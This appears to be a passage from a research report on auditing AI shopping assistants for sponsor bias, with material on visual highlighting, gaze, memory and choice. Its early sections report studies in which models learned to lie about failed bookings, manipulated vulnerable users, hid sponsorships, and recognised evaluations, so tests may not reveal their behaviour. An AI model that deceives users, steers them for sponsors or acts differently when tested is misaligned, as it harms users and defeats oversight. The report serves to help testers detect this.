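Training a model to win approval creates a different problem, because the model can learn to mislead users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users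 out of travelling. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but nudged users away from booking instead.

In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not change. The experiment used no real users, and its models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the reason the model lied about failed bookings applies to glasses too, because a wearer who never learns about a better coffee on the shelf has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

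In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Training for sales may have similar side effects. In simulations from El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

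An assistant can also inherit bias from the services it consults. A shopping site that takes a share of each sale earns more when people buy expensive versions of a product, as *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out, so it has a reason to rank them higher. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents search more extensively than people but are still less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings. If the glasses look up coffees on such a site, they may miss the cheapest one, even if the operator has no deal with anyone. A tester can check for this by shuffling the search results while keeping the shelf the same.

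Revenue gives operators a more direct reason to accept bias. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show advertisements below its responses to users on its free and Go plans, and Google includes them in its AI search summaries. Anthropic has promised that Claude will have no advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its answers. A chat window can show advertisements separately from answers, but glasses without a display have no separate area on a screen for them.

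### What a hint about sponsors does

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models behave when their operator has sponsors. Each model acted as a travel assistant, with hidden instructions that encouraged but did not require it to recommend certain airlines. It then chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at about half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship.

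Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold. Every trial included a sponsored flight, and it always cost more. The percentages therefore show how often the models failed to recommend the cheaper flight, but not how much of that the sponsorship caused. A paired test would measure this by also running each trial without a sponsor.

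Wu and colleagues then had users ask to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. They never gave false details about either flight, but when they mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and concealed the price 21% of the time. An accuracy check would pass all of these answers, as well as a true label such as "second cheapest of the five", so the tester has to record omissions.

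Telling the assistant to put users first may not solve the problem either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. The user's own request had more effect in the replication by Maier and colleagues, where sponsored recommendations by ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This works better on a phone than through earbuds, since few people in a shop will listen to a feature-by-feature comparison of five coffees.

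All these models received the hint in text, so a tester with access to the instructions could find and remove it. That may not always be possible. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies artificial neurons associated with particular brands and shows that adjusting them makes a model promote a brand more. An operator could sell those adjustments to advertisers without writing any instruction. An outside tester could still compare how the model treats different brands, but would need the operator's help to run the same model without the adjustment.

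### Tests for manipulative language

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for manipulation in general. Its 660 prompts are designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, flattery, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three of them also judged the answers, finding the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and favouritism towards the developer appeared in 29%. Because the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products, which is where an operator would probably mention a sponsor.

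*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. Some participants talked to a model told to pursue a hidden goal through manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but told not to deceive, and the rest read information cards. In the conversations about public policy, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the model told not to deceive. But the two models were about equally effective at changing participants' beliefs about policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

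Counting manipulative phrases is a poor guide to influence even in conversation, and for a highlight, which has no words, the count is always zero. A paid highlight looks like any other, so even a perfect judge could not identify the bias from one image. The tester has to compare many scenes to see it. *DarkBench*'s sneaking prompts come closest to testing what glasses do, but there the judge can compare the summary with the original text. A summary of a shelf has no original text, so the tester needs the prepared list of facts about the shelf.

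### How an assistant can pass and still be biased

The scenes may be too easy to reveal bias. If one coffee is much cheaper than the rest, even a biased assistant may highlight it for a user who wants to save money. Allouah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price gap was small, and that errors became rarer as the gap grew. A test set therefore needs plenty of scenes where the options differ only slightly, in roughly the proportion that users will meet them. Results could also be misleading if edited packets look pasted in, or if test shelves hold five items when real ones hold fifty.

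When an assistant personalises its behaviour, an average across users can hide a serious bias. Suppose an assistant favours sponsors only with the 2% of users who are easiest to influence, like the targeted users in the study by Williams and colleagues. About 8 of 400 pairs with randomly chosen user profiles would involve such a person. If those 8 all favoured the sponsor and random variation split another 44 pairs evenly, the count would be 30 to 22 in the sponsor's favour. McNemar's statistic would be 1.2, so the assistant would pass. The tester should run all 400 scenes with each kind of user who might be treated differently, such as someone tired, wealthy or inclined to trust the assistant. This would still miss bias affecting a group the tester has not thought of, and a test of single scenes can't detect an assistant that gradually changes what its user likes.

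A result also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the original study implied about 71%. They think the most likely explanation is that the model offered under that name had changed. In the mock shop, Google's preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products from the bottom row, but the official release that replaced it tended to choose from the top row. OpenAI's flattering update had passed its offline tests, and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An operator should rerun the paired scenes after any change to the model, its instructions or the rankings it uses, and keep some scenes out of development so that engineers can't tune the assistant to them.

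The hardest problem is that the assistant may recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested less often. A tester can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. The evidence is less clear on whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

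Models may also adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard tests of political bias partly measure this tendency. Comparing two versions of a scene removes any effect that is the same in both, such as a generally more cautious tone, but it can't detect favouritism toward sponsors if the assistant stops favouring them whenever it suspects a test.

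The best check is to use scenes from real life. With users' permission, an operator can record ordinary sessions, replay them with sponsorship switched on and off, and compare the results with those from the prepared scenes. The operator should also compare the replayed output with what the assistant showed at the time. If sponsors have a 2-point advantage in the prepared scenes but a 12-point advantage in the recorded ones, the assistant hasn't passed.

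## Measuring what highlighting makes people look at and miss

A paired-scene test can show that an assistant outlines the sponsored coffee more often, but the outline has no effect on a user who never looks at it. Researchers have tested many ways of drawing people's gaze, mostly by showing still pictures to seated volunteers and tracking their eye movements with a camera. Far fewer have checked what people missed as a result.

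The eye moves in jumps, three or four a second, and pauses after each one. Researchers call the pause a fixation and treat it as evidence that the person looked at something. Only the centre of a person's view is sharp. The blurry area around it, called peripheral vision, helps determine where the eye jumps next, and many subtle highlights work by changing something in that area.

### How software changes salience

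Salience depends on contrast with the surroundings. Software can estimate it with a saliency map, which scores each point in an image by how much its brightness, colour and other features differ from those nearby. Mendez, Schmalstieg and Feiner, in *Experiences on Attention Direction through Manipulation of Salient Features*, used these scores to edit photographs. Their program measured how much a chosen area stood out, then adjusted the brightness, saturation and hue of the rest of the picture to make that area stand out more. In two of their example pictures, pixel values changed by only about 2% on average.

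Other programs sharpen the target and blur the rest, or make the target flicker. *Flicker Observer Effect* (2017) used flicker of 60 to 72 cycles a second, which people can detect in their peripheral vision but not when they look directly at it.

An assistant on a phone can do all this to the camera's picture before showing it. See-through glasses can't, because light from the shelf reaches the eye directly and the display can only add to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a packet has a brightness of 100 units and its surroundings 80. Its contrast is the difference divided by the brightness of the surroundings:

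(100 − 80) / 80 = 25%

A phone could raise the contrast to 100% by dimming the surroundings to 50 units of light. Glasses would have to add 60 units to the packet to reach the same contrast. In sunlight 100 times as bright, adding 60 units would raise the contrast from 25% to less than 26%.

*Artificial Blur Effect for Optical See-through Near-Eye Displays* (Sinaei, Iwai and Sato, 2025) describes a prototype that avoids this limit. Tiny mirrors separate the incoming light into two areas, and a lens that changes focus 60 times a second blurs one of them. To keep the two areas equally bright, the device has to block all the light for part of each cycle, which darkens the view.

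Smith and Henderson (2010), in *The causal influence of visual salience on gaze guidance*, changed the salience of one object within a scene. Removing the object's salience had little effect on where people looked, but increasing it had a significant effect. Glasses can increase an object's salience, so their inability to dim things may protect users less than it seems to.

### Drawing the eye to a chosen place

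Bailey, McNamara and colleagues (2009), in *Subtle Gaze Direction*, showed ten people 40 pictures for eight seconds each. Five saw the pictures unchanged. For the other five, a spot about a centimetre wide pulsed ten times a second in a dull part of the picture, and an eye tracker switched it off as soon as the eye started to move towards it, so viewers never got a clear look at it.

For about 75% of the spots, people's eyes moved in the right direction within half a second, far more often than chance would produce. A movement counted only if it pointed within 10 degrees of the spot, which about one random jump in 18 would do, and people make about two jumps in half a second. Their gaze came within 5 centimetres of the spot 69% of the time, but they often then looked away at something more interesting.

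Only one participant reported anything unusual about the pictures. Yet the group that saw the pulsing spots rated the pictures' quality at 6.17 out of 10 on average, while the other group rated it at 7.07. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the spots kept viewers from looking at the parts they wanted to see. The evidence for this difference is weaker than reported, because the calculation treated 400 ratings from ten people as independent, and one or two harsh raters in a group of five could account for much of the gap.

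Mendez and colleagues edited photographs to draw people's eyes to a target area, using a method that doesn't need an eye tracker to work. Thirty people looked at 27 outdoor scenes for five seconds each. In the edited versions, the average time before they looked at the target area fell from 3.84 to 3.38 seconds, and the total time they spent looking at it nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.34 seconds. In a separate set of artificial images, changing brightness or saturation alone drew the eye, but changing hue alone had no significant effect.

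Veas and colleagues (2011), in *Directing attention and influencing memory with visual saliency modulation*, applied this kind of editing to video and ran three studies, on awareness, attention and memory. They concluded that it could shift attention and influence which regions people remembered without perceptibly changing the picture. Such a technique would be useful to an operator, since users can't object to a highlight they don't see. However, the next group to try the technique cast doubt on the claim that nobody could see the changes.

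In *Look over there!* (2022), Sutton, Langlotz and colleagues moved the technique to see-through glasses. Because the glasses couldn't darken the surroundings, the software added light in patterns that changed saturation, contrast and sharpness. Participants saw ten images for five seconds each, with and without this change, and the researchers analysed the gaze of 19 participants. People looked at the target more often when the software had changed the scene, and when they did look, they reached it 0.3 to 1.1 seconds sooner on average. The number of people who looked at the target rose by two to ten for nine of the images and fell from four to two for the tenth.

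The change was visible, and average naturalness ratings fell from 5.3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Quality ratings fell too. Sutton and colleagues argue that the range in which a cue works without being noticed is much narrower than earlier work suggested, and that the right strength depends on the scene. A busy shelf is difficult because a packet surrounded by other bright packets needs a stronger cue.

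These participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a better eye tracker instead of the glasses. The headset displayed the view through the glasses, captured by a camera. When 15 other people looked through a pair directly, the eye tracking was good enough to use for only eight. Those eight also looked at the targets more often, but whether they looked sooner depended on how the researchers counted people who never looked.

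### Circles and subtle cues

Sutton and colleagues also showed the images with a plain circle around the target. Participants' gaze then covered 12% of the image on average, a third less than the 18% it covered when the cue was subtle. The circles always came last, after participants had seen each image twice, so boredom may explain some of the narrowing.

A later experiment, *Flicker Augmentations* (Sutton, Langlotz and colleagues, 2024), makes that explanation less likely. It compared outlines, flicker and subtle changes in salience at four strengths, using 80 images and 28 people, and varied the order. Outlines reduced the area people explored even at the lowest strength. At higher strengths, flicker usually drew the eye fastest, held it longest and narrowed exploration the most. The subtle changes drew the eye more slowly but left people freer to look around.

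This creates a trade-off for anyone judging manipulation. Participants in the 2022 experiment regarded the circles as added to the picture and the subtle changes as part of it. At the coffee shelf, a user who sees a circle can ask why it is there, but may see less of the shelf. A subtle cue lets the user notice more of the shelf but gives them less reason to suspect that anyone is steering them. An operator therefore can't defend a cue merely by pointing out that it is unobtrusive.

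Newer techniques are meant to hide the cue almost completely. In *ChromaGazer* (Tosa, Hattori and colleagues, 2024), part of a picture alternated between two colours more than 25 times a second, so fast that the colours nearly blended. Twenty-nine people searched for characters in crowded scenes from the *Where's Wally?* books. They found the characters faster with the colour cue than without it, and fastest with a circle as the cue.

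Tosa and colleagues say that the cue redirected gaze without conscious awareness. But they had set its strength at the level where people in an earlier test had a 75% chance of noticing that the colour wasn't uniform, and participants rated the altered pictures as less natural than the originals. The study also didn't establish that the cue left exploration unchanged. It found no significant narrowing, but it had usable gaze data from at most 23 people and didn't include an equivalence test, which would have checked whether any narrowing was smaller than a limit chosen beforehand.

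In *Saccaidance*, Nara, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025) hid a pattern that became visible only while the eye was moving. Their screen cycled through colours 480 times a second, with the pattern slightly out of step. The colours blended when the eye was still, but the pattern's edges separated into coloured fringes when it jumped. Twenty-four people searched a grid of 774 digits for a single "2" among "5"s, and found it faster with the pattern.

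Participants also explored less of the grid, but the search ended when they found the target, so quicker searches covered less of it. This explanation doesn't apply to the circles in the 2022 experiment, where everyone had a fixed five seconds.

Nara and colleagues sometimes placed a cue on the wrong digit. A visible box in the wrong place led four people to press the button for a "5", while the hidden pattern misled nobody. This suggests that people trust an explicit mark enough to skip checking what is inside it, whereas the subtler cue influenced where they looked but they still judged the digit for themselves. There were only a few such trials, though, and the hidden pattern was not well hidden, since more than half of the participants could describe its shape afterwards.

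Outlines and flicker need no special hardware. A second study in *Flicker Augmentations* tested flicker on 20 people wearing augmented-reality glasses, who moved freely while picking out tools from a table. The subtler cues are harder to use outside the laboratory. The technique from 2022 needed a camera aligned with the wearer's eye, and a mobile version lagged by 300 to 500 milliseconds, long enough for a highlight to slide onto the neighbouring packet when the user turned their head. *Saccaidance* needs a 480 Hz screen. Phones are closer to the laboratory conditions because software controls the whole picture they show.

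### Looking at something and remembering it

Eye tracking can't show that a person took in what they looked at. In *Impact of Subtle Gaze Direction on Short-Term Spatial Information Recall* (Bailey, McNamara and colleagues, 2012), 30 people saw 25 pictures for five seconds each. After each picture the screen went blank and a recorded voice asked them to mark where certain objects had been, such as every duck on a pond. For 20 of the people, pulsing spots drew attention to the right objects in some pictures and to irrelevant places in others. The other ten saw no spots.

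| | No cue | Cues in the wrong places | Cues on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the number of objects | 1.49 | 1.45 | 0.76 |
| Average error in location, in pixels | 134 | 161 | 99 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the right objects | 8.7% | 12.5% | 15.2% |

Cues on the right objects roughly halved the counting error. Cues in the wrong places made people remember locations less accurately, even though they looked at the right objects for longer than people who had no cues. A tester who measured only gaze would have concluded that the misplaced cues helped. As in the 2009 experiment, the statistical tests treated each answer as independent, so the results are less certain than they appear.

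*Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene* (Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic memory test. Thirty-two people wearing see-through headsets stood in the doorway of an office that contained 16 real objects and 16 virtual ones. In each of four 45-second rounds, they tried to find objects on a list. They then took a surprise memory test on 32 objects that hadn't been on the list, half of which had never been in the room.

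People remembered large and medium-sized virtual objects better than real ones of similar size. The odds of recalling a large virtual object were about three times those for a large real one. There was no clear difference for smaller objects. A virtual object such as a printer is different from a highlight, but the result suggests that people can remember things drawn by the headset better than things that are really there.

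Kunapuli and colleagues then replayed each person's view through five computer models of salience. None significantly predicted which objects people would remember, and salience explained less than 1% of the variation. So an operator who finds that the sponsored packet scores no higher than its rivals on a saliency map has learned little about what users will remember. Salience can still matter a lot in simpler displays. Constant and Kerzel (*Cues improve visual working memory*, 2024) report that telling people which items matter improves their memory of them but doesn't cancel the advantage of items that stand out. If the same is true at a shelf, a user who knows to look for the price by weight may still remember the outlined packet best.

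### What people miss beside a highlight

In *Surgeons Blinded by Enhanced Navigation*, Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Some saw ordinary video, and others saw it with anatomical outlines drawn on top. The outlines made people more accurate, but those who had them were much less likely to notice two unexpected things in plain view near the target, one of which was a serious complication. The outlines drew attention away from these things even though nobody had designed them to conceal anything, as someone might with a malicious overlay.

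Highlighting can also lead people to treat unmarked areas as safe. This can happen in clinics where software puts prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied cases in which the software had failed to mark a cancer, and found that readers with the prompts were less likely to detect it than readers without them.

Both mechanisms could operate in a shop. An outline around the sponsored coffee might keep a user from noticing a half-price sign two packets along, much like the surgeons' error. The error in mammogram reading is more likely when users know what the highlight means. If glasses are meant to outline every product that contains nuts but miss one, a user with an allergy may pick up that product with more confidence than someone without glasses who had to read the packet. An assistant that catches 95% of such products could still be dangerous for anyone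 with an allergy who stops reading labels.

The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to shopping, because surgeons and radiologists are experts concentrating on a demanding task, whereas a shopper may be glancing around with time to spare. Walking could also make the effect larger or smaller. *On the Go with AR* (2025) notes that researchers understand little about how using augmented reality on the move affects attention.

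### What a highlight can do for a shopper

Highlights also help people find things they have chosen to look for. In *Situated Brushing and Linking in Virtual and Augmented Reality*, Quijano-Chavez, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a small supermarket out of steel shelves covered with life-size posters of products. Forty people wearing headsets had to find, for example, the gluten-containing product with the most fat. They filtered the products on a virtual tablet and selected the ones they wanted, and the headset outlined the matching packets on the shelves. Without a system like this, a shopper would have to read the small print on about a hundred packets.

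In this design the user sets the criteria, and the highlight only marks the tablet's answer on the shelf. The experiment compared three styles of highlight and had no condition without one, so it didn't measure how much time the highlights saved. People were faster and more accurate when they saw the physical shelves through the headset's cameras than when they saw a fully virtual copy, which is a reason to be careful with results from simulations.

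The style of the highlight matters too. An earlier study of the same task by Doerr and colleagues found that thin outlines were easy to overlook and that colouring in the whole product hid its details. A highlight that covers the weight or ingredients removes information from the user's view, even if it marks the right product.

### A test of looking, remembering and missing

A test for the coffee shelf needs to measure all three. Before the test starts, the tester decides what a user with a given request should notice, and leaves at least one of those things unmarked. Suppose users ask for the cheapest coffee, and a small shelf sign shows that one of the unsponsored coffees is half price today, which makes it the cheapest.

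The tester then assigns users at random to see no highlight, a highlight on a random packet, a highlight on the sponsored packet or a highlight on the half-price packet. All users get the same amount of time, so that nobody explores less by finishing early. The following results are invented, for 200 users in each condition.

| Highlighted packet | Looked at the sponsored packet | Noticed the half-price sign |
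|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| Random | 57% | 62% |
| Sponsored | 85% | 55% |
| Half-price | 50% | 88% |

The sponsored highlight increased looks by 25 points and reduced awareness of the sign by 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points on the second figure. The random highlight reduced awareness by only 8 points because it landed on the half-price packet one time in five. Awareness was 33 points lower with the sponsored highlight than with one that served the request. These figures don't measure how many of the extra looks would turn into purchases.

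Eye tracking supplies the data for the first column, but the tester has to decide how to count people who never look. Suppose 10 of 20 people look at a packet without a highlight and 16 of 20 look with one, and those who look take an average of two seconds either way. Among the people who looked, the highlight made no difference to speed. If the tester gives everyone else the full five seconds, the averages become 3.5 and 2.6 seconds, and the highlight appears to have saved almost a second. The see-through experiment with eight usable participants gave conflicting answers depending on which method the researchers used. It is clearer to report the share of people who looked separately from how quickly they did.

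The tracker must also be accurate enough to tell neighbouring packets apart. In that experiment its average error was 2.4 degrees, or about 4 centimetres on a shelf one metre away and 8 centimetres at two metres. At that distance, a look at the sponsored coffee could easily register as a look at the packet beside it. The headset used in the main experiment had an error of 0.8 degrees, or less than 3 centimetres at two metres.

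After the users leave the shelf, the tester gives them a surprise memory test on which products and signs they saw. The test should include some that weren't there, as Kunapuli and colleagues did, because otherwise a person who says "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. d′ ("d-prime") corrects for this by comparing how often people say "yes" to things that were present and things that were absent. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The office experiment produced a d′ of 0.98, equivalent to saying "yes" to 69% of the objects that were there and 31% of those that weren't. The tester should calculate d′ separately for highlighted and unmarked products, since a highlight could improve memory of one packet and worsen memory of the other four.

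A surprise memory test works only once per user. In the office experiment, people remembered somewhat more after the researchers had told them to expect a test. Each user can therefore give only one unprepared answer about the half-price sign, so the test needs many users. If 70% of users notice the sign without a highlight, an operator who wants to show that its highlight reduces that share by less than 5 percentage points needs at least 455 users in each condition, even if the two groups turn out to notice the sign equally often. An experiment with 30 people might find "no significant difference", but that would be very weak evidence that the highlight has so small an effect.

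The test is worth repeating with people who are moving around, since a user in a real shop turns, walks and gets interrupted. *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (2025) draws on four similar indoor and outdoor studies that asked people whether they had come across particular objects, such as a fire hydrant, during another task. The memory test and the half-price sign would also work for earbuds and for glasses without a display, where the highlight is a chime or the first brand the voice mentions. The highlighting experiments described here all used visual cues, so someone testing those devices would have no published effect to compare with and would have to rely on the condition without a highlight.

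## Estimating how far attention changes a choice

Sutton and colleagues found that visual cues can get more people to look at a target, but not everyone who looks at a product buys it. To predict how an outline affects sales, a tester needs to know how strongly extra looking affects what people pick. The best-known model of this process implies a large effect, but the effect has been much smaller in experiments that manipulate where people look.

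### Evidence that builds up while the eyes move

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed the attentional drift-diffusion model for choices between two items. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and changes every millisecond. The person takes the left item if the total reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. Random noise shifts the total, so people sometimes choose the item they like less. The total also drifts steadily, in a direction and at a speed that depend on what the two items are worth to the person and which one they are looking at.

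While the person looks at the left item, the total changes each millisecond by:

d(L − θR) + noise

While they look at the right item, it changes by:

d(θL − R) + noise

L and R are the values of the left and right items, and d sets how fast evidence accumulates. The factor θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the value of the item the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if θ is 0, that item's value counts for nothing until the person looks at it.

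Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 39 hungry students. The students rated 70 snacks on a scale from −10 to 10, chose one snack from each of 100 pairs while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and then ate one of the snacks they had picked. The best fit had d = 0.0002 per millisecond, θ = 0.3 and noise with an SD of 0.02 per millisecond. Versions with θ fixed at 1 or at 0 fitted significantly worse.

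Now suppose a user is deciding between two coffees, the sponsored one on the left and a rival on the right, and values both at 5. While the user looks at the sponsored coffee, the drift is:

0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 per millisecond

While the user looks at the rival, it is −0.0007. If each coffee gets half of the user's gaze, the two drifts cancel and the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either. If an outline raises the sponsored coffee's share of gaze to 60%, the average drift becomes:

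0.6 × 0.0007 − 0.4 × 0.0007 = 0.00014 per millisecond

For a constant drift m, noise σ and barriers at +1 and −1, the chance of reaching the upper barrier first is:

1 / (1 + e^(−2m/σ²)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) ≈ 67%

Raising the sponsored coffee's share of gaze by 10 percentage points raises its share of choices by 17 points. With these settings, a decision takes about 2.4 seconds on average, so a 60% share of gaze means looking at the sponsored coffee for only about half a second longer than at the rival.

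The result depends heavily on θ. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to each student separately, the average θ was 0.52. Using 0.52 in the example, with everything else unchanged, lowers the prediction from 67% to 62%. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, also estimated θ at 0.52 when both snacks stayed on the screen, but at 0.29 when each snack disappeared as soon as the person looked away from it. When people liked two snacks equally, they were 2.5 times as likely to choose the one they had looked at last if both were visible, and five times as likely if the other was hidden. The higher θ is the better guess for an outline seen through glasses, because the rival packets on a shelf stay in view. A phone assistant that shows one product card at a time is closer to the hidden condition.

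### What the average leaves out

The calculation averages the two drifts with 60:40 weights, as if the user looked at both coffees at once, but real gaze alternates between them. Half a second on the sponsored coffee moves the total by 0.35 on average, over a third of the way to the barrier, so the order of the looks matters as well as their total length. The model predicts that people will tend to choose whatever they looked at last, because the total usually moves towards that item's barrier while they look at it. The share of gaze is also partly a result of the decision, because looking stops when the total reaches a barrier.

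A more serious difficulty is that people look longer at things they already prefer. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out that a person who wants to choose well without wasting time should look at options that seem valuable but whose value is still uncertain. Studying a coffee they are unlikely to choose, whatever the packet says, would help them little. The snack choosers in Eum and colleagues' experiment behaved roughly like this, dividing their gaze evenly between equally liked snacks and otherwise looking longer at the one they liked more. If a user who likes the sponsored coffee looks at it 60% of the time and then buys it, the eye-tracking record would be the same whether or not looking at it influenced the choice. Krajbich and colleagues warned that their data could not establish that gaze caused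 the choices.

People may also look at an item because they have just chosen it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two predictions of the model on data from earlier snack experiments, including the original one.

Because θ multiplies value, the model predicts that gaze matters more when both options are worth more. If both coffees are worth 2, a 60% share of gaze gives the sponsored one a 57% chance of being chosen in the averaged model, and if both are worth 8, a 75% chance. The last look should therefore affect the choice more between two well-liked snacks than between two mediocre ones. In the data, its effect was the same or weaker for well-liked snacks. The model also predicts that someone who picks the snack they rated lower will usually have spent extra time looking at it, since the extra looking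 changed the decision. But the gap in looking time between the chosen and rejected snacks was no larger for these choices than for others.

Zylberberg and colleagues then built a rival model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. The person decides, looks at the chosen snack, and then presses the key. This model reproduced the link between the last look and the choice. It also correctly predicted that people would keep turning towards the chosen snack after pressing the key. However, it underestimated how well total looking time predicted choice, and it couldn't explain why a longer first look made people more likely to choose that snack even when they then looked at the other one. The researchers concluded that gaze partly shapes a choice and partly follows it. The value of θ fitted to ordinary choices reflects both effects, so the 67% in the worked example is probably too high for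 an outline that only attracts the eye.

### Experiments that change where people look

To separate cause from consequence, researchers have to control attention themselves. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011) did this by varying brightness. Seven hungry people ranked 15 snacks and then made 1,050 choices each. Every choice was between two snacks, each surrounded by eight others as in a vending machine. The researchers dimmed everything on the screen except one of the two to 65% of its normal brightness. The display lasted between 70 and 500 milliseconds before a pattern covered it, and people chose by moving their eyes to one side.

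When people saw the snacks for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness affected their choices more than preference did. With longer displays, preference mattered more, although brightness still had a measurable effect at half a second. Brightness mattered most when people had only a weak preference. If they ranked the bright snack below the dim one, but by fewer than seven places, they still chose it at least 40% of the time. When the gap was wider and they had at least 300 milliseconds to look, they chose their favourite, the dim snack, more than 70% of the time.

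In two further experiments, five people had to keep a running count of coloured crosses while choosing, to simulate shopping during a phone call. The display now lasted up to 1.5 seconds, and brightness influenced choices at every duration. Preference became the stronger influence only at 1.5 seconds when people answered with eye movements, and at one second when they pressed keys.

These results show that salience can change what people choose, but they are less useful for estimating how much an outline would increase sales. The thousands of trials measure the effect precisely, but only in seven people and then five, who may not be typical. One of the two snacks was bright in every trial, so the comparison is between highlighting one product and highlighting its competitor. Adding a highlight to an ordinary shelf would have a smaller effect. Nobody measured what happens after two seconds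 or ten.

Many other experiments have controlled attention more directly, for example by showing one item for longer. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled their results for choices between two options, where a target picked at random would be chosen 50% of the time if attention had no effect.

| What the researchers controlled | Share choosing the target | 95% confidence interval |
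|---|---|---|
| Total time each option was visible | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% |
| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% |

Adjusting for unpublished results lowered the figures slightly. The comparison with the model's 62% or 67% is rough because the experiments shifted attention by different amounts. However, Zylberberg and colleagues also regard effects of 2 to 4 points as much smaller than the model implies. The third row is especially relevant to highlights. An outline that only makes people look at the sponsored coffee sooner may have almost no effect on sales, whereas one that holds their gaze may increase sales a little.

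*The power of attention* (Ghaffari and Fiedler, 2018) tried to separate how much gaze influences choice from how much preference guides gaze. In its second study, 100 people made moral choices and choices that affected others. The researchers showed them the options one at a time, in sequences copied from the eye movements of people who had decided freely. Participants were more likely to choose the option shown last. But guided attention changed only 1.2% of choices overall and accounted for at most 11.3% of the usual link between gaze and choice. People's developing preferences explained the rest of that link.

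Directing people's attention may also affect their later choices. Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich, in *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice*, trained people to look towards one side of a screen and found that their later choices were biased towards that side. If highlights train people in the same way, a tester who alternates highlighted and plain shelves for the same user could underestimate the effect, because the highlights would also influence choices from the plain shelves.

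### Choosing the moment to ask

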